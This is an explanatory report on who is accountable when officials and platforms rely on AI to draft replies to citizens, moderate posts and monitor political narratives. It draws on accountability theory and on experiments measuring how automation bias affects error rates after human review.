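# Human accountability in AI-assisted political communication and platform moderation

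## The three workflows and the meaning of accountability

Public bodies, politicians and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing share of the routine work around political speech. Software drafts replies to citizens' letters, removes posts that appear to break a platform's rules, and groups public posts so that analysts can see which political claims are spreading. A person is usually involved in the process, and the organisation tends to name that person when asked who is in charge. How much the person can change varies greatly between processes, as does the chance that anyone will have to explain a mistake.

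The EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, traces automated moderation from spam filters and keyword lists to the AI systems that Facebook described in 2017. When the pandemic shrank the moderation workforce in 2020, platforms relied more on those systems and kept doing so afterwards.

The three workflows mainly use two kinds of AI system. A classifier assigns an item to a category, usually with a score for how likely the item is to belong there. The organisation picks a threshold and applies a certain treatment to items that score above it. A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and can write, summarise and classify, so one product often both classifies items and generates text.

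### A reply to a citizen

Suppose a parent emails the British Department for Education about school admissions. The Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter*, a public record of December 2025 about a pilot tool, describes what happens next:

1. An official pastes the email into the tool. The official can still answer by hand, as before.
2. The tool searches the department's briefing packs, which hold its standard lines, and passes the relevant passages to GPT-4o, an LLM made by OpenAI. The policy teams that maintain the packs determine what a draft can contain.
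3. The LLM produces a draft. The official can edit it, rewrite it or throw it away.
4. The official copies the text into a new email, checks it again and sends it. Nobody can stop the reply after this.
5. The parent reads the answer and perhaps acts on it. A parent who doubts it can write back, which is the only recourse for the public that the department lists.

The official formally holds nearly all the power, at steps 3 and 4. But the department expects average drafting time to fall from about 30 minutes to one minute, and it gives no figure for how long checking takes. Officials previously had to read the briefing pack, which runs from 20 to 200 pages, to write a reply. Now they can send one without opening the pack. The developers restricted the model to the packs to prevent invented answers. This does not help when a pack is out of date, and the documents the department lists for training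 and testing include briefs from October 2022 and August 2023.

Other choices come before any drafting. The FCDO's *Correspondence Triage*, a record from the British foreign ministry, describes a tool that labels every email to the ministry's correspondence address, on average 30,540 a month, by type and theme. One label, "No Response Required", is for emails that are offensive or ask no policy question. Staff review the emails afterwards and can overwrite the label. In acceptance testing this label was right 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held across the whole mailbox, about 3,000 emails a month would either wrongly receive the label or wrongly go without it. Hopkins, in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, argues from experience in the British public sector that such early records settle what the next person regards as relevant, well before anyone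 takes a formal decision. The labels are a fair example, because an official reads an email differently when it is already marked as needing no answer.

### A removed post

The second workflow is content moderation. The most detailed public description comes from the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). The Board is a group of outside experts that reviews moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. A user uploads a video of a military strike, and the following steps lead to its removal:

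1. A classifier scores the video for the probability of a violation, its severity and how fast the post is spreading. The people who wrote the policy and trained the classifier have shaped the score, though none of them has seen the video.
2. Depending on the score, the system leaves the video up, removes it or sends it to a human moderator. Whoever sets the threshold changes the outcome for a great many posts at once.
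3. If the video reaches a moderator, the moderator can keep it up. If the system has already removed it, this step does not occur.
4. The video disappears and the user gets a notice. The user's account may also collect a penalty.
5. The user can appeal. A person or another automated process can restore the video, and the Oversight Board can overrule Meta in the few cases that it takes.

All five steps can happen without a person looking at the post. During the Israel–Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds for removing content from the region, so its systems removed posts that were only slightly likely to break the rules. One removed post showed the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta removed it and then rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, without human review of either decision. People determined this outcome when they lowered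 the threshold.

Automated systems can also spread a human reviewer's mistake. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have already ruled on, and its systems apply the same ruling to every copy. One reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to such a bank, and the systems then removed it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 per cent won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. This is overenforcement, the removal or restriction of content that broke no rule, and in this case the content was a protest against the state.

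In the European Union, the notice at step 4 is a statement of reasons, which the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to send to any user whose content they restrict. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement includes the type of restriction, the grounds for it, and the facts and circumstances behind the decision. Platforms also file these statements in a public database. As of early September 2026, the Commission had received about 3.8 billion statements over six months, and 43 per cent of the decisions were fully automated. It is not known how many concerned political speech. Unsafe products and missing consumer information are among the most frequent violations.

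### A reported campaign

The third workflow is narrative monitoring, which means collecting and grouping public posts to track political claims and the accounts that spread them. In an invented example, a ministry hires an analyst to find out whether online anger about a new fuel tax is spontaneous.

1. The analyst chooses the platforms, keywords and dates, and so determines which accounts can turn up at all.
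2. An LLM sorts the posts by the claim they make, and a second program links accounts that posted nearly the same words at nearly the same time. The person who set the cut-off for "nearly" has a large say in the result.
3. The software returns a cluster of 400 accounts with the label "coordinated campaign". The analyst can read the posts and reject the label.
4. The analyst writes a report. A manager or the ministry can ask for the evidence.
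5. A minister repeats the finding in public, or the ministry reports the accounts to the platform. The account holders can deny it, if they hear of it.

The inference at step 3 is the weak point. Matching text is good evidence that people used a common template but poor evidence that they are fake or paid, since charities and trade unions routinely give supporters a text to send. The FCDO's triage tool also identifies identical email campaigns, but staff use a match only to handle similar letters in the same way. In the invented case, the match supports a public accusation, and no one outside the analyst's office has to see the posts before the minister speaks.

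### Four degrees of human involvement

"Human in the loop" covers all of these arrangements, so it helps to separate four degrees of involvement.

A person may *decide with AI advice*. The system supplies a score or an old answer, and the person forms a judgement and makes the decision. FCDO officials work roughly like this when they write replies, using a tool that looks up earlier responses but does not write new ones.

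A person may instead *approve an AI output*, as the official with the finished draft does. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Correspondence Drafting Tool* adds several layers of approval after a first human review. An approver can produce an outcome by doing almost nothing, whereas someone who decides with advice has to do some work first. For example, The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT as Congress Ramps Up AI* (2026), citing Washington Post reporting, describes an amendment to a defence bill in the US Congress. The summary attached to it opened with leftover chatbot text that included the words "Claude responded", so if anyone approved it, they can hardly have read the first line.

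Both of these count as case-by-case review, because a person examines each decision. Under supervisory review, a person *supervises by sample*. Staff write the rules, watch the error rates and recheck a selection of cases, but most decisions take effect without anyone seeing them. Meta is shifting more of its enforcement to AI and describes the human role largely in these terms. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026) describes the company's experts as writing the policies and designing, training and evaluating the systems.

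At the last degree, the reviewer *sees only appeals*, and so learns of a mistake only if the affected user notices it and complains. The Al-Shifa case involved even less human review than this.

An organisation can move cases between degrees of automation by changing a setting. After the Oversight Board criticised the automated removal of a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms, Meta improved the way its systems read text in images. In one 30-day period of 2023, the change helped send to human review an additional 2,500 pieces of content that the systems would previously have removed outright. Public data rarely show how automated a given decision was. The record format in the European Commission's *API and Schema* has separate fields for automated detection and automated decision, but the decision field allows the value "partially", which could apply whether a moderator thought hard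 about a score or just clicked "approve".

Supervision by sample usually tracks precision, the share of flagged or removed items that the system flagged or removed correctly. Recall is the share of the items it should have caught that it did catch. The two can differ widely. The FCDO's model for finding which minister an email addresses had precision of about 95 per cent and recall of about 75 per cent, so it was seldom wrong when it named a minister but missed about a quarter of the names. Lowering a system's threshold generally raises recall but lowers precision, a trade-off Meta accepted in 2023. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta began to publish "enforcement precision" worldwide as its measure of mistakes. Volume matters as much as the percentage, because a platform that removes a million posts at 95 per cent precision has wrongly removed 50,000.

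The first two degrees depend on a reviewer who is willing to disagree with the system. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong automated suggestion without checking it or despite contrary information. An official who sends a draft with a superseded admissions rule makes this error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A moderator who reviews only what a classifier queues will make this error whenever a threat in coded language scores too low to enter the queue. Experiments have produced both kinds of error, and the review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links both to imperfect decision aids.

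### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be one official or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a court or a parliament.

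Bovens insists on the last element, the possibility of consequences, because without it, he argues, the actor is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress, often through parliamentary pressure on a minister. The power to block or amend a decision also counts as a consequence, so the Oversight Board qualifies as a forum when it reverses a removal.

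This narrow definition excludes transparency and advance control, which organisations often offer in place of accountability. Transparency, such as a published record or a database of 3.8 billion statements, gives a forum material to work with but does not oblige anyone to read it and ask questions. Advance control works through orders, rules and checks, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also places accountability after the fact, even where a forum watches the conduct as it happens. An official who reads a draft before sending it is therefore exercising control. Accountability begins when somebody can ask that official, or the department, why the reply was wrong and can attach consequences to the answer.

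By this test, the three workflows look rather different from their step lists. The parent can question the department but has no power over it without the help of a member of parliament or an ombudsman. The analyst has a forum, since the ministry can query the report and end the contract. But the ministry may be happy with the finding, and the 400 account holders have no standing in the relationship.

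Accountability also differs from moral responsibility, which concerns whether a person deserves blame and usually depends on what the person knew and could have done. It differs too from legal liability, which concerns whether the law imposes a penalty or a duty to compensate. The three overlap, and Bovens treats courts as one type of forum, the least ambiguous one because its standards are written down. But a minister can resign over an official's letter without having done anything blameworthy or unlawful, and an analyst who never opened the posts may deserve blame without ever having to explain that failure.

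The Colombian cartoon shows why the separation is useful. The reviewer who added it to the bank made a single error, so heavy blame for the mass removal would be disproportionate. The failure to act on some 210 successful appeals was arguably worse, but it is hard to attribute to any individual. Meta still had to answer to the Board for the result. Bovens notes that a forum can hold an organisation to account without first establishing which official met the criteria for responsibility. He considers it morally more adequate to judge individuals by their own contribution, but outsiders can seldom work out who contributed what. He calls this the problem of many hands, and in these workflows the contributors include whoever chose a threshold or last updated a briefing pack.

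## Who should answer when a person and an AI system decide together

Suppose a tenant writes to a ministry to ask whether he can claim a home-heating grant. According to the reply drafted by an LLM, only homeowners qualify, but the ministry opened the scheme to tenants in April. A junior official approves the letter, the tenant does not apply, and he loses £900. The case is invented, but the arithmetic is realistic. The official has forty seconds per letter. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she can read 160 words in that time, which is less than a one-page draft and leaves no time for the tenant's letter or the rules of the scheme. She approves 630 letters in a seven-hour day.

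Responsibility for this letter could plausibly fall on the official who approved it, the minister in whose name it went out, the ministry, the company that built the model, or several of these, each for a different failure. The choice depends on when it is fair to hold anyone responsible and whether the AI system changes that.

### How responsibility goes missing

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands long before Bovens took it up. In his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, he argued that the two usual solutions, hierarchical and collective responsibility, distort the notion of responsibility. He preferred personal responsibility, which rests on two criteria.

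Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, sets out a causal and a volitional criterion for responsibility. A person meets the causal criterion if the outcome would not have happened without their act or omission. They meet the volitional criterion if they could have done otherwise, and the main excuses are ignorance and compulsion. In the heating case, the official, the manager who set the pace and the team that bought the tool all meet the causal criterion, but each can offer an excuse.

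The official can say that if she had not approved the letter, a colleague would have. Thompson rejects this excuse because every colleague could use it too, and then no one would be responsible. The manager can say that he could not have known this particular letter was wrong. Thompson replies that the manager is still responsible if he should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable. If one draft in a hundred contains a false rule, the manager can calculate that the official sends about six false rules a day.

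Thompson concedes that this approach has a limit. If the same false rule goes out to 3,000 tenants, an investigator could assign a share of blame to everyone who made a mistake and still find that the harm far exceeds the sum of the individual faults.

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher then at the University of Kassel, goes further in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who is responsible for what it does. He too starts from the premise that a responsible person must know the relevant facts and have control over what happens. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible while it works as the manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on experience that neither of them can fully inspect, so neither can predict it. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the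 traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines and will therefore face harms for which it cannot justly blame anyone.

The ministry seems to have avoided this gap by having a person check each draft. Matthias calls that solution trivial in a note about software that diagnoses lung cancer. The developers made the software for places without an expert, and nobody would need it if every machine could have an expert beside it. The ministry has a milder version of the same problem, because a check thorough enough for the official to take real responsibility for the letter would use up much of the time the tool saves.

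The argument's weak premise is the one about prediction. Nobody could have predicted that this letter would contain this false rule, but anyone who deploys an LLM to write about eligibility can predict that some letters will contain one. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because a percentage is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but a manager who sets a quota needs only a rough error rate, and Thompson's standard of negligence requires nothing more. The responsibility gap may well exist for one sentence in one letter, but it does not extend to the decision to send out 630 barely read letters a day.

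### How it lands on the wrong person

In practice, people rarely conclude that nobody is to blame and tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that designers, managers, regulators and operators share control over automated systems, but the press and official rules still place responsibility on the operator. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for a failure over which she had little control. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation while the operator takes the blame.

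One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the automation handed control back, and pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring systems failed to recover from a stall. American news reports led with the pilots' errors, and one mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish adds that regulators certifying an autopilot treat it as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure. A ministry that describes its process as "AI drafts, official checks" has adopted a similar definition, under which any false rule in a letter it sends counts as the official's failure to check.

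Still, the operators in these cases did make mistakes. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, they shut off pumps that would have helped to cool the reactor. Elish accepts this, and explains that they had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. The ministry's official is in a similar position if she can judge the draft only by how plausible it sounds. But Elish sets no threshold for how little control is too little, and she supports the concept with a handful of well-known accidents. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The blame went to the software and the manufacturer, partly because investigators had worked for months before the public heard of it. Elish studies how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves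 legal liability aside. The moral crumple zone is best read as a prediction about who will be blamed in the days after a publicised failure, not as a judgment about whether the operator deserves it.

Sometimes the organisation helps the blame along. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows to be against it, and then tells the angry specialists that the committee decided. On their definition, an agent launders its agency when five conditions hold:

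1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It gives another process, person or entity a causal part in that area.
3. It ascribes qualities such as neutrality or reliability to what that other party does.
4. It thereby obscures its own causal part.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

Their clearest public-sector case is the Houston school district, which used a commercial scoring system to identify ineffective teachers. In the first three years, between 20 and 25 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective lost their jobs. The district defended the system as a reliable measure of students' progress, which is different from a teacher's contribution to that progress. It also refused to correct individual scores, because correcting one meant paying to reanalyse the whole district, which could change every other teacher's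 score.

The ministry could launder its agency most obviously by saying "the system made an error." Because the second condition also allows the other party to be a person, the ministry could do the same by saying "an official checks every letter." It would then be crediting the check with a reliability that forty seconds cannot provide, and leading people to question the official rather than the quota.

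Rubel and colleagues answer the objection that laundering is only a metaphor by arguing that it is no more metaphorical than money laundering, since in both cases someone hides a source by mixing it with something respectable. The fifth condition seems more open to objection. Whether an account is adequate depends on what the organisation owed people, so two critics who disagree about that will also disagree about whether it laundered anything. Rubel and colleagues expect such disagreement about one of their own cases, Facebook's automated advertising categories. A public body's duty is usually clearer. They praise a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a commercial risk score in sentencing only if independent factors supported the sentence, because a judge who must give reasons of her own cannot point to the score when someone asks for them.

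### What control would have to mean

The theories so far concern what happens after a failure, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what a system would have to be like for someone to be fairly held responsible for its results. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but they intend their account to apply more widely. They begin by claiming that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person can press the button and still lack the information, options or mental capacity to respond properly.

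They propose two necessary conditions. One, *tracking*, requires the whole arrangement of people, software and interface to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, so that its behaviour would change if they changed. They illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and so gave correct answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A drafting tool might similarly get most eligibility letters right only because most applicants own their homes. If changing the applicant to a tenant left the answer the same, the tool would fail the condition, even if most of its letters were correct.

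*Tracing* requires that one can follow an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, who need not be the one who acted last. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person's past to a chain of several people. Operators have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check feasible. In the heating case, a link to the current guidance beside each claimed rule would help make the check feasible.

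The account leaves open whose reasons the system should track. They can be a designer's or a legislator's, and they can be bad. A system might respond very well to a minister's wish to clear the backlog by Friday. The two philosophers accept that their condition rules this out only when combined with a judgement about which reasons are relevant. In a letter about a grant, the tenant's entitlement plainly matters more than the backlog, so the condition gives some guidance. It would help much less in a dispute over which political posts a platform should remove, where people disagree about which reasons matter.

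### Five answers

The case for making *the approver* answer is that she was the last person who could have stopped the letter. She is easy to identify, and she did approve a false statement. But she contributed less to the error than whoever allowed only forty seconds for review. If the ministry disciplines her and keeps that limit, her successor will have no more time to catch errors.

One reason for *the minister* to answer is that parliament can question her and voters can remove her. The tenant can complain about a letter with the minister's name on it without knowing how the ministry works internally. Legal responsibility for a published text is a separate matter. Yet Thompson warns that leaders who could not have prevented an outcome often "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. The minister is to blame only if she contributed something herself, for example by approving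 the plan after officials told her about the pace.

The ministry chose the tool, the task and the staffing. It can also do what the tenant most needs, which is to pay him and correct the other letters. Thompson doesn't object to holding organisations responsible, only to holding them alone responsible, because then either all the members are equally to blame or all are excused. Another problem is that a ministry would pay with taxpayers' money.

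*The vendor* knows most about how often the model produces false statements. A warning about such errors plausibly transfers responsibility only if the customer can act on it. On Matthias's rule, any such warning in the documentation would leave responsibility with the operator, because the model was working as specified. This looks too generous to vendors, as a general warning would excuse nearly anything. The vendor should answer if it sold the tool as fit for unreviewed eligibility advice, concealed a known error rate, or replaced the model without telling the ministry. It does not seem responsible for the quota.

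The answer *several parties for different failures* fits the theories best, provided that someone first finds out what went wrong. If the guidance still excluded tenants, the policy team that maintains it should answer for the false rule. If the guidance was right and the model produced the rule anyway, the team that tested and accepted the tool should answer for it, perhaps along with the vendor. In either case, the manager is responsible for the pace. Thompson recommends describing outcomes as specifically as possible because few people can be said to have caused "a failure of public information", even when someone decided on a pace of forty seconds.

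The problem with this last answer is that the tenant would have to wait for an investigation and might then receive five partial explanations. It works better as a rule for allocating blame inside the ministry. The ministry should answer to him for the whole letter from the start and work out who contributed what afterwards.

### When is it fair to blame the official?

The verdict on the official changes a good deal with her circumstances. In each row below, she approves the same false letter.

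| Time per letter | What she knows | Her authority | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | Only the draft | Can refuse, but refusals count against her quota | Little or no blame |
| 10 minutes | Only the draft, with nobody to ask | Can refuse freely | Little blame |
| 40 seconds | Remembers that tenants qualify, and notices the error | Can refuse freely | Clear blame |
| 10 minutes | Has the current rule one click away and training in its use | Can refuse freely | Clear blame for this letter |
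| 10 minutes | Knows that the draft is false | Has to send it if her manager insists | None for the sending if she objected; some if she kept quiet |

More time does little to help an official who has nothing to compare the draft with. An official who already knows the rule and spots the error can reject the draft in a moment, so the quota is a poor excuse. The last row shows that even an official who cannot refuse usually has some alternative, such as reporting the error. Thompson makes the same point about officials who say they had no choice. They normally mean that they did not choose their options, and one can still judge what they did with the options they had.

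Four conditions for fair blame follow from this:

- **Authority.** She can refuse the draft, and refusing does not cost her so much that the power exists only on paper.
- **Information.** She can see the facts that would reveal the error, which here means the current rule and the tenant's situation.
- **Time.** She has long enough to use that information on every letter for which she answers.
- **Competence.** She understands the subject and knows how the tool tends to fail.

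An official who checks an AI system's work needs authority, time, information and competence, since lacking any one of them can make the check worthless. If she lacks authority or time, she may have the excuse of compulsion, and if she lacks information or competence, the excuse of ignorance. All four come in degrees. An official with three minutes and a clumsy rulebook may deserve some blame, though less than one with ten minutes and a direct link. Even a well-placed official will miss some errors because of automation bias, so a single oversight is weaker evidence of carelessness in her than in someone who writes her own letters.

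The idea of tracing adds an exception. The official's excuse fails if she lacks competence because she skipped the training, or lacks time because she rushed through the queue to leave early. By the same reasoning, a manager who says he did not know how long a proper check takes should have to explain why he never timed one.

### An organisation without a culprit

Perhaps nobody in the ministry did anything blameworthy, even though the tenant received a false answer. Suppose the manager set the forty seconds two years ago, when the drafts came from a library of texts that lawyers had approved. Another team later replaced the library with an LLM, after tests in which a specialist with plenty of time caught every error. Each decision was reasonable given what the people who made it knew, but it was nobody's job to consider them together.

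The ministry can still be accountable for this, because accountability in Bovens's sense does not require a guilty individual. Philosophers disagree about whether organisations are moral agents. Thompson thinks the answer has little practical importance, since an organisation can be fined or condemned either way, and compensation and deterrence work just as well. The ministry also had the ability, which none of its members had separately, to arrange for someone to compare the review time with the new tool. The tenant had a claim to a correct answer whether or not any official had a guilty mind.

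An organisation may still pay, apologise and carry on as before. Thompson's remedy is prospective design responsibility. After a failure, the organisation names specific people who must monitor its procedures and change them, or recommend changes. If the same kind of failure recurs, it is clear whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the outcome. These overseers should be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information comes from years inside the organisation and from friendships there. In the ministry, the overseer might be a senior official outside the correspondence unit who sees a sample of the letters and can halt the tool. If she learns about the forty seconds and does nothing, she is to blame for the next false letter.

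### Does sharing responsibility make people careless?

Dividing responsibility in this way may make everyone less careful. If the official knows that her manager, the policy team and the vendor will also have to answer for the letter, she may read it less closely, and each of them may rely on her to catch what they miss. Thompson himself observes that if everyone is responsible, "no one is likely to do anything about it". One might conclude that a single person should answer for the whole letter, even if that is less fair, because the prospect of blame will keep her attentive.

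The threat of blame doesn't give the official more time, though. At forty seconds per letter, a careful official and a careless one will send out many of the same errors. Thompson argues that incentives are less likely to work when they target acts for which people could not reasonably believe themselves responsible. Putting most of the blame on the official also takes pressure off the people who could slow the pace, and it gives her a reason to keep quiet about mistakes she discovers later.

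It also matters what people share responsibility for. Five people who are jointly responsible for "accuracy" may each wait for the others to act. That is much less likely if one of them maintains the guidance, another tests the tool and a third sets the pace, because each person's failure is then visible as their own. Thompson remarks that his remedy ironically creates more hands, but hands with more precisely defined responsibilities. One person's fault also need not reduce another's. If the official recognised that the rule was false and sent it anyway, she is no less to blame because the policy team had left an old page online.

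The objection still has some force when several people check the same thing in succession, as may happen with the layers of approval at the Crown Prosecution Service. Each reader may assume that another will read the letter properly. A ministry can reduce this risk by having one reader compare the stated rule with the guidance and another compare the reply with the tenant's question. Whether two such readers catch more errors than one reader with twice the time is an empirical question that the philosophical arguments do not settle.

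The opposite mistake is to divide responsibility so finely that nobody is named. Thompson's example is the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately assigned no individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson understands this reasoning but thinks such a report is an inadequate guide for later decision-makers, who cannot tell from it which choices they should make differently. An inquiry into the heating letters that found only "systemic weaknesses" would have the same defect. The inquiry would need to establish at least who chose the figure of forty seconds, what that person knew about the tool, and who could have changed the figure once the first complaint arrived.

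## Automation bias: how it works and how large it is

If the ministry gave its official ten minutes per letter instead of forty seconds, she would have less excuse for approving a false draft, but she might still do it. People with time, training and the relevant facts also accept wrong suggestions from automated systems. In experiments, they do so at rates between about 7 and 80 per cent. The range is wide partly because researchers count different things.

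People sometimes accept an error because they already believed it, which is not automation bias. The official, for example, may have thought all along that only homeowners qualify for the grant. To show bias, researchers have to find out what people decide without the suggestion, either by asking for their own answer first or by giving a comparison group no suggestion. An experiment that skips this step can still measure how many errors get past a reviewer, which is what matters to the tenant.

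### Why reviewers accept wrong suggestions

Approving a draft takes one click, while rejecting it means looking up the rule and writing something else. This difference in effort favours the suggestion even if the reviewer doesn't particularly trust the machine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) take their explanation from research on survey coding, where people check codes that someone else has assigned. According to that research, these checkers save mental effort where they can and rely on shortcuts. They also expect the existing codes to follow some logic, so they give wrong codes the benefit of the doubt.

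A reviewer saves more effort by skipping a hard check than an easy one. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites evidence that automation bias increases as verification becomes more complex. The official can spot a misspelt name at a glance, but she has to search the guidance to spot a superseded eligibility rule.

Reviewers also tend to check a system less carefully when it has been reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Some of this is sensible, since a reliable source needs less checking than an unreliable one. But it means that as a model improves and makes fewer errors, its reviewers become less likely to catch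 each one. It is less clear whether people form their impression of a system's reliability early. Beck and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment in which users relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses, but their own experiment found no such effect.

Trust in the source is harder to separate from trust in the advice. In an experiment described in the medical imaging paper, Gaube and colleagues gave people human-written advice but labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried. LLMs may change this, because their advice differs from a simple alert or score. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that LLMs attach fluent explanations, which make advice more credible, and write in the same voice about every subject. A letter about heating grants will therefore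 read as well as one about school admissions, even if the tool has current rules only for admissions.

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7 per cent of assessments, with or without time pressure, but time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors larger. These figures are descriptive and come from a reduced sample, so they do not rule out that time pressure also affects how often such errors occur.

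The last cause is diluted responsibility, which may make it feel safer to approve a false draft than to overrule a correct one. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes were the same. Letting a suggestion stand can feel like inaction. This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence from AI review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability, task and interface among the factors that appear to affect how large automation bias is and how long it persists. This does not establish that naming a responsible person eliminates the bias.

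### What review does to the error rate

The damage depends on how often the system is wrong and on what the reviewer does when it is right. Three numbers give the error rate after review:

**E = p·a + (1 − p)·o**

*p* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, *a* is the chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong one, and *o* is the chance that she overrides a right one. The first product is the rate of errors she lets through, and the second is the rate of errors she adds. The formula assumes that every case has two possible answers, one of them correct, so rejecting a wrong suggestion always produces the right answer.

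Suppose a tool decides whether applicants qualify for a grant and is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. A reviewer accepts 60 per cent of the wrong decisions and overrides 3 per cent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, she accepts 60 of the 100 wrong ones and overrides 27 of the 900 right ones. That makes 87 errors, or 8.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the tool alone. If she accepts 80 per cent of the wrong decisions instead, the total rises to 107 errors, or 10.7 per cent, which is more than the tool makes alone.

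Review reduces errors only if she corrects more decisions than she spoils, that is, if *p*(1 − *a*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*o*. With *p* at 10 per cent and *o* at 3 per cent, she breaks even when she accepts 73 per cent of the wrong decisions. This condition becomes much harder to meet as the tool improves. The table keeps *a* at 60 per cent and *o* at 3 per cent.

| Wrong suggestions (*p*) | Errors after review (*E*) | Highest *o* at which review does no harm |
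|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 0.4% |

With the best of these tools, a reviewer who overrides 3% of the correct decisions more than triples the number of errors. Good tools may still need review, because the formula treats all errors as equal. A wrongly refused grant may be much worse than a wrongly paid one, so a reviewer who concentrates on refusals can be worth having even if the total number of errors rises.

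Assuming only two possible answers also overstates the reviewer's accuracy, because she can replace a false letter with another false one. If one in five of her replacements for false letters is also false, the first example has 8 more errors per 1,000 decisions, and its error rate rises from 8.7 to 9.5 per cent. In moderation, the reviewer cannot correct errors on posts that the classifier scores too low to enter her queue. If 50 of the 100 wrong decisions never reach her, she will correct 20 instead of 40.

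### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues tested three of the causes in one experiment with 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, imitating mistakes that LLMs had made on the same kind of table.

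The design was 2×2×2, which means that it varied three conditions independently and so produced eight groups:

- Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they called a figure wrong. The others only had to call it wrong.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10 per cent.

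The results come from the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Beck and colleagues call accepting a wrong figure "undercorrection" and rejecting a right one "overcorrection", and these correspond to *a* and *o* in the formula.

Participants who had to enter a value made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures, as the saved-effort explanation predicts, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68 per cent compared with 66 per cent), though a regression that controlled for other differences between participants showed no change. The abstract describes the extra work as reducing engagement and leading people to accept errors, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence that people correct less when correcting takes effort. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader could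 easily conclude, wrongly, that the extra work made the results worse.

Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus meaningfully affected later performance. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus made no difference because participants were already trying hard, or because £0.75 for the top tenth was too little to matter. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, so their mistakes were not simply a result of rushing.

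The strongest predictor was the participants' attitude to AI. A week before the task, some of them had completed a six-question survey on AI and automation. The more sceptical half corrected more figures, including more that were right, but were more accurate overall because they accepted fewer wrong ones. The association remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. However, only 1,230 participants had taken the survey. Attitudes also cannot be assigned at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain the difference.

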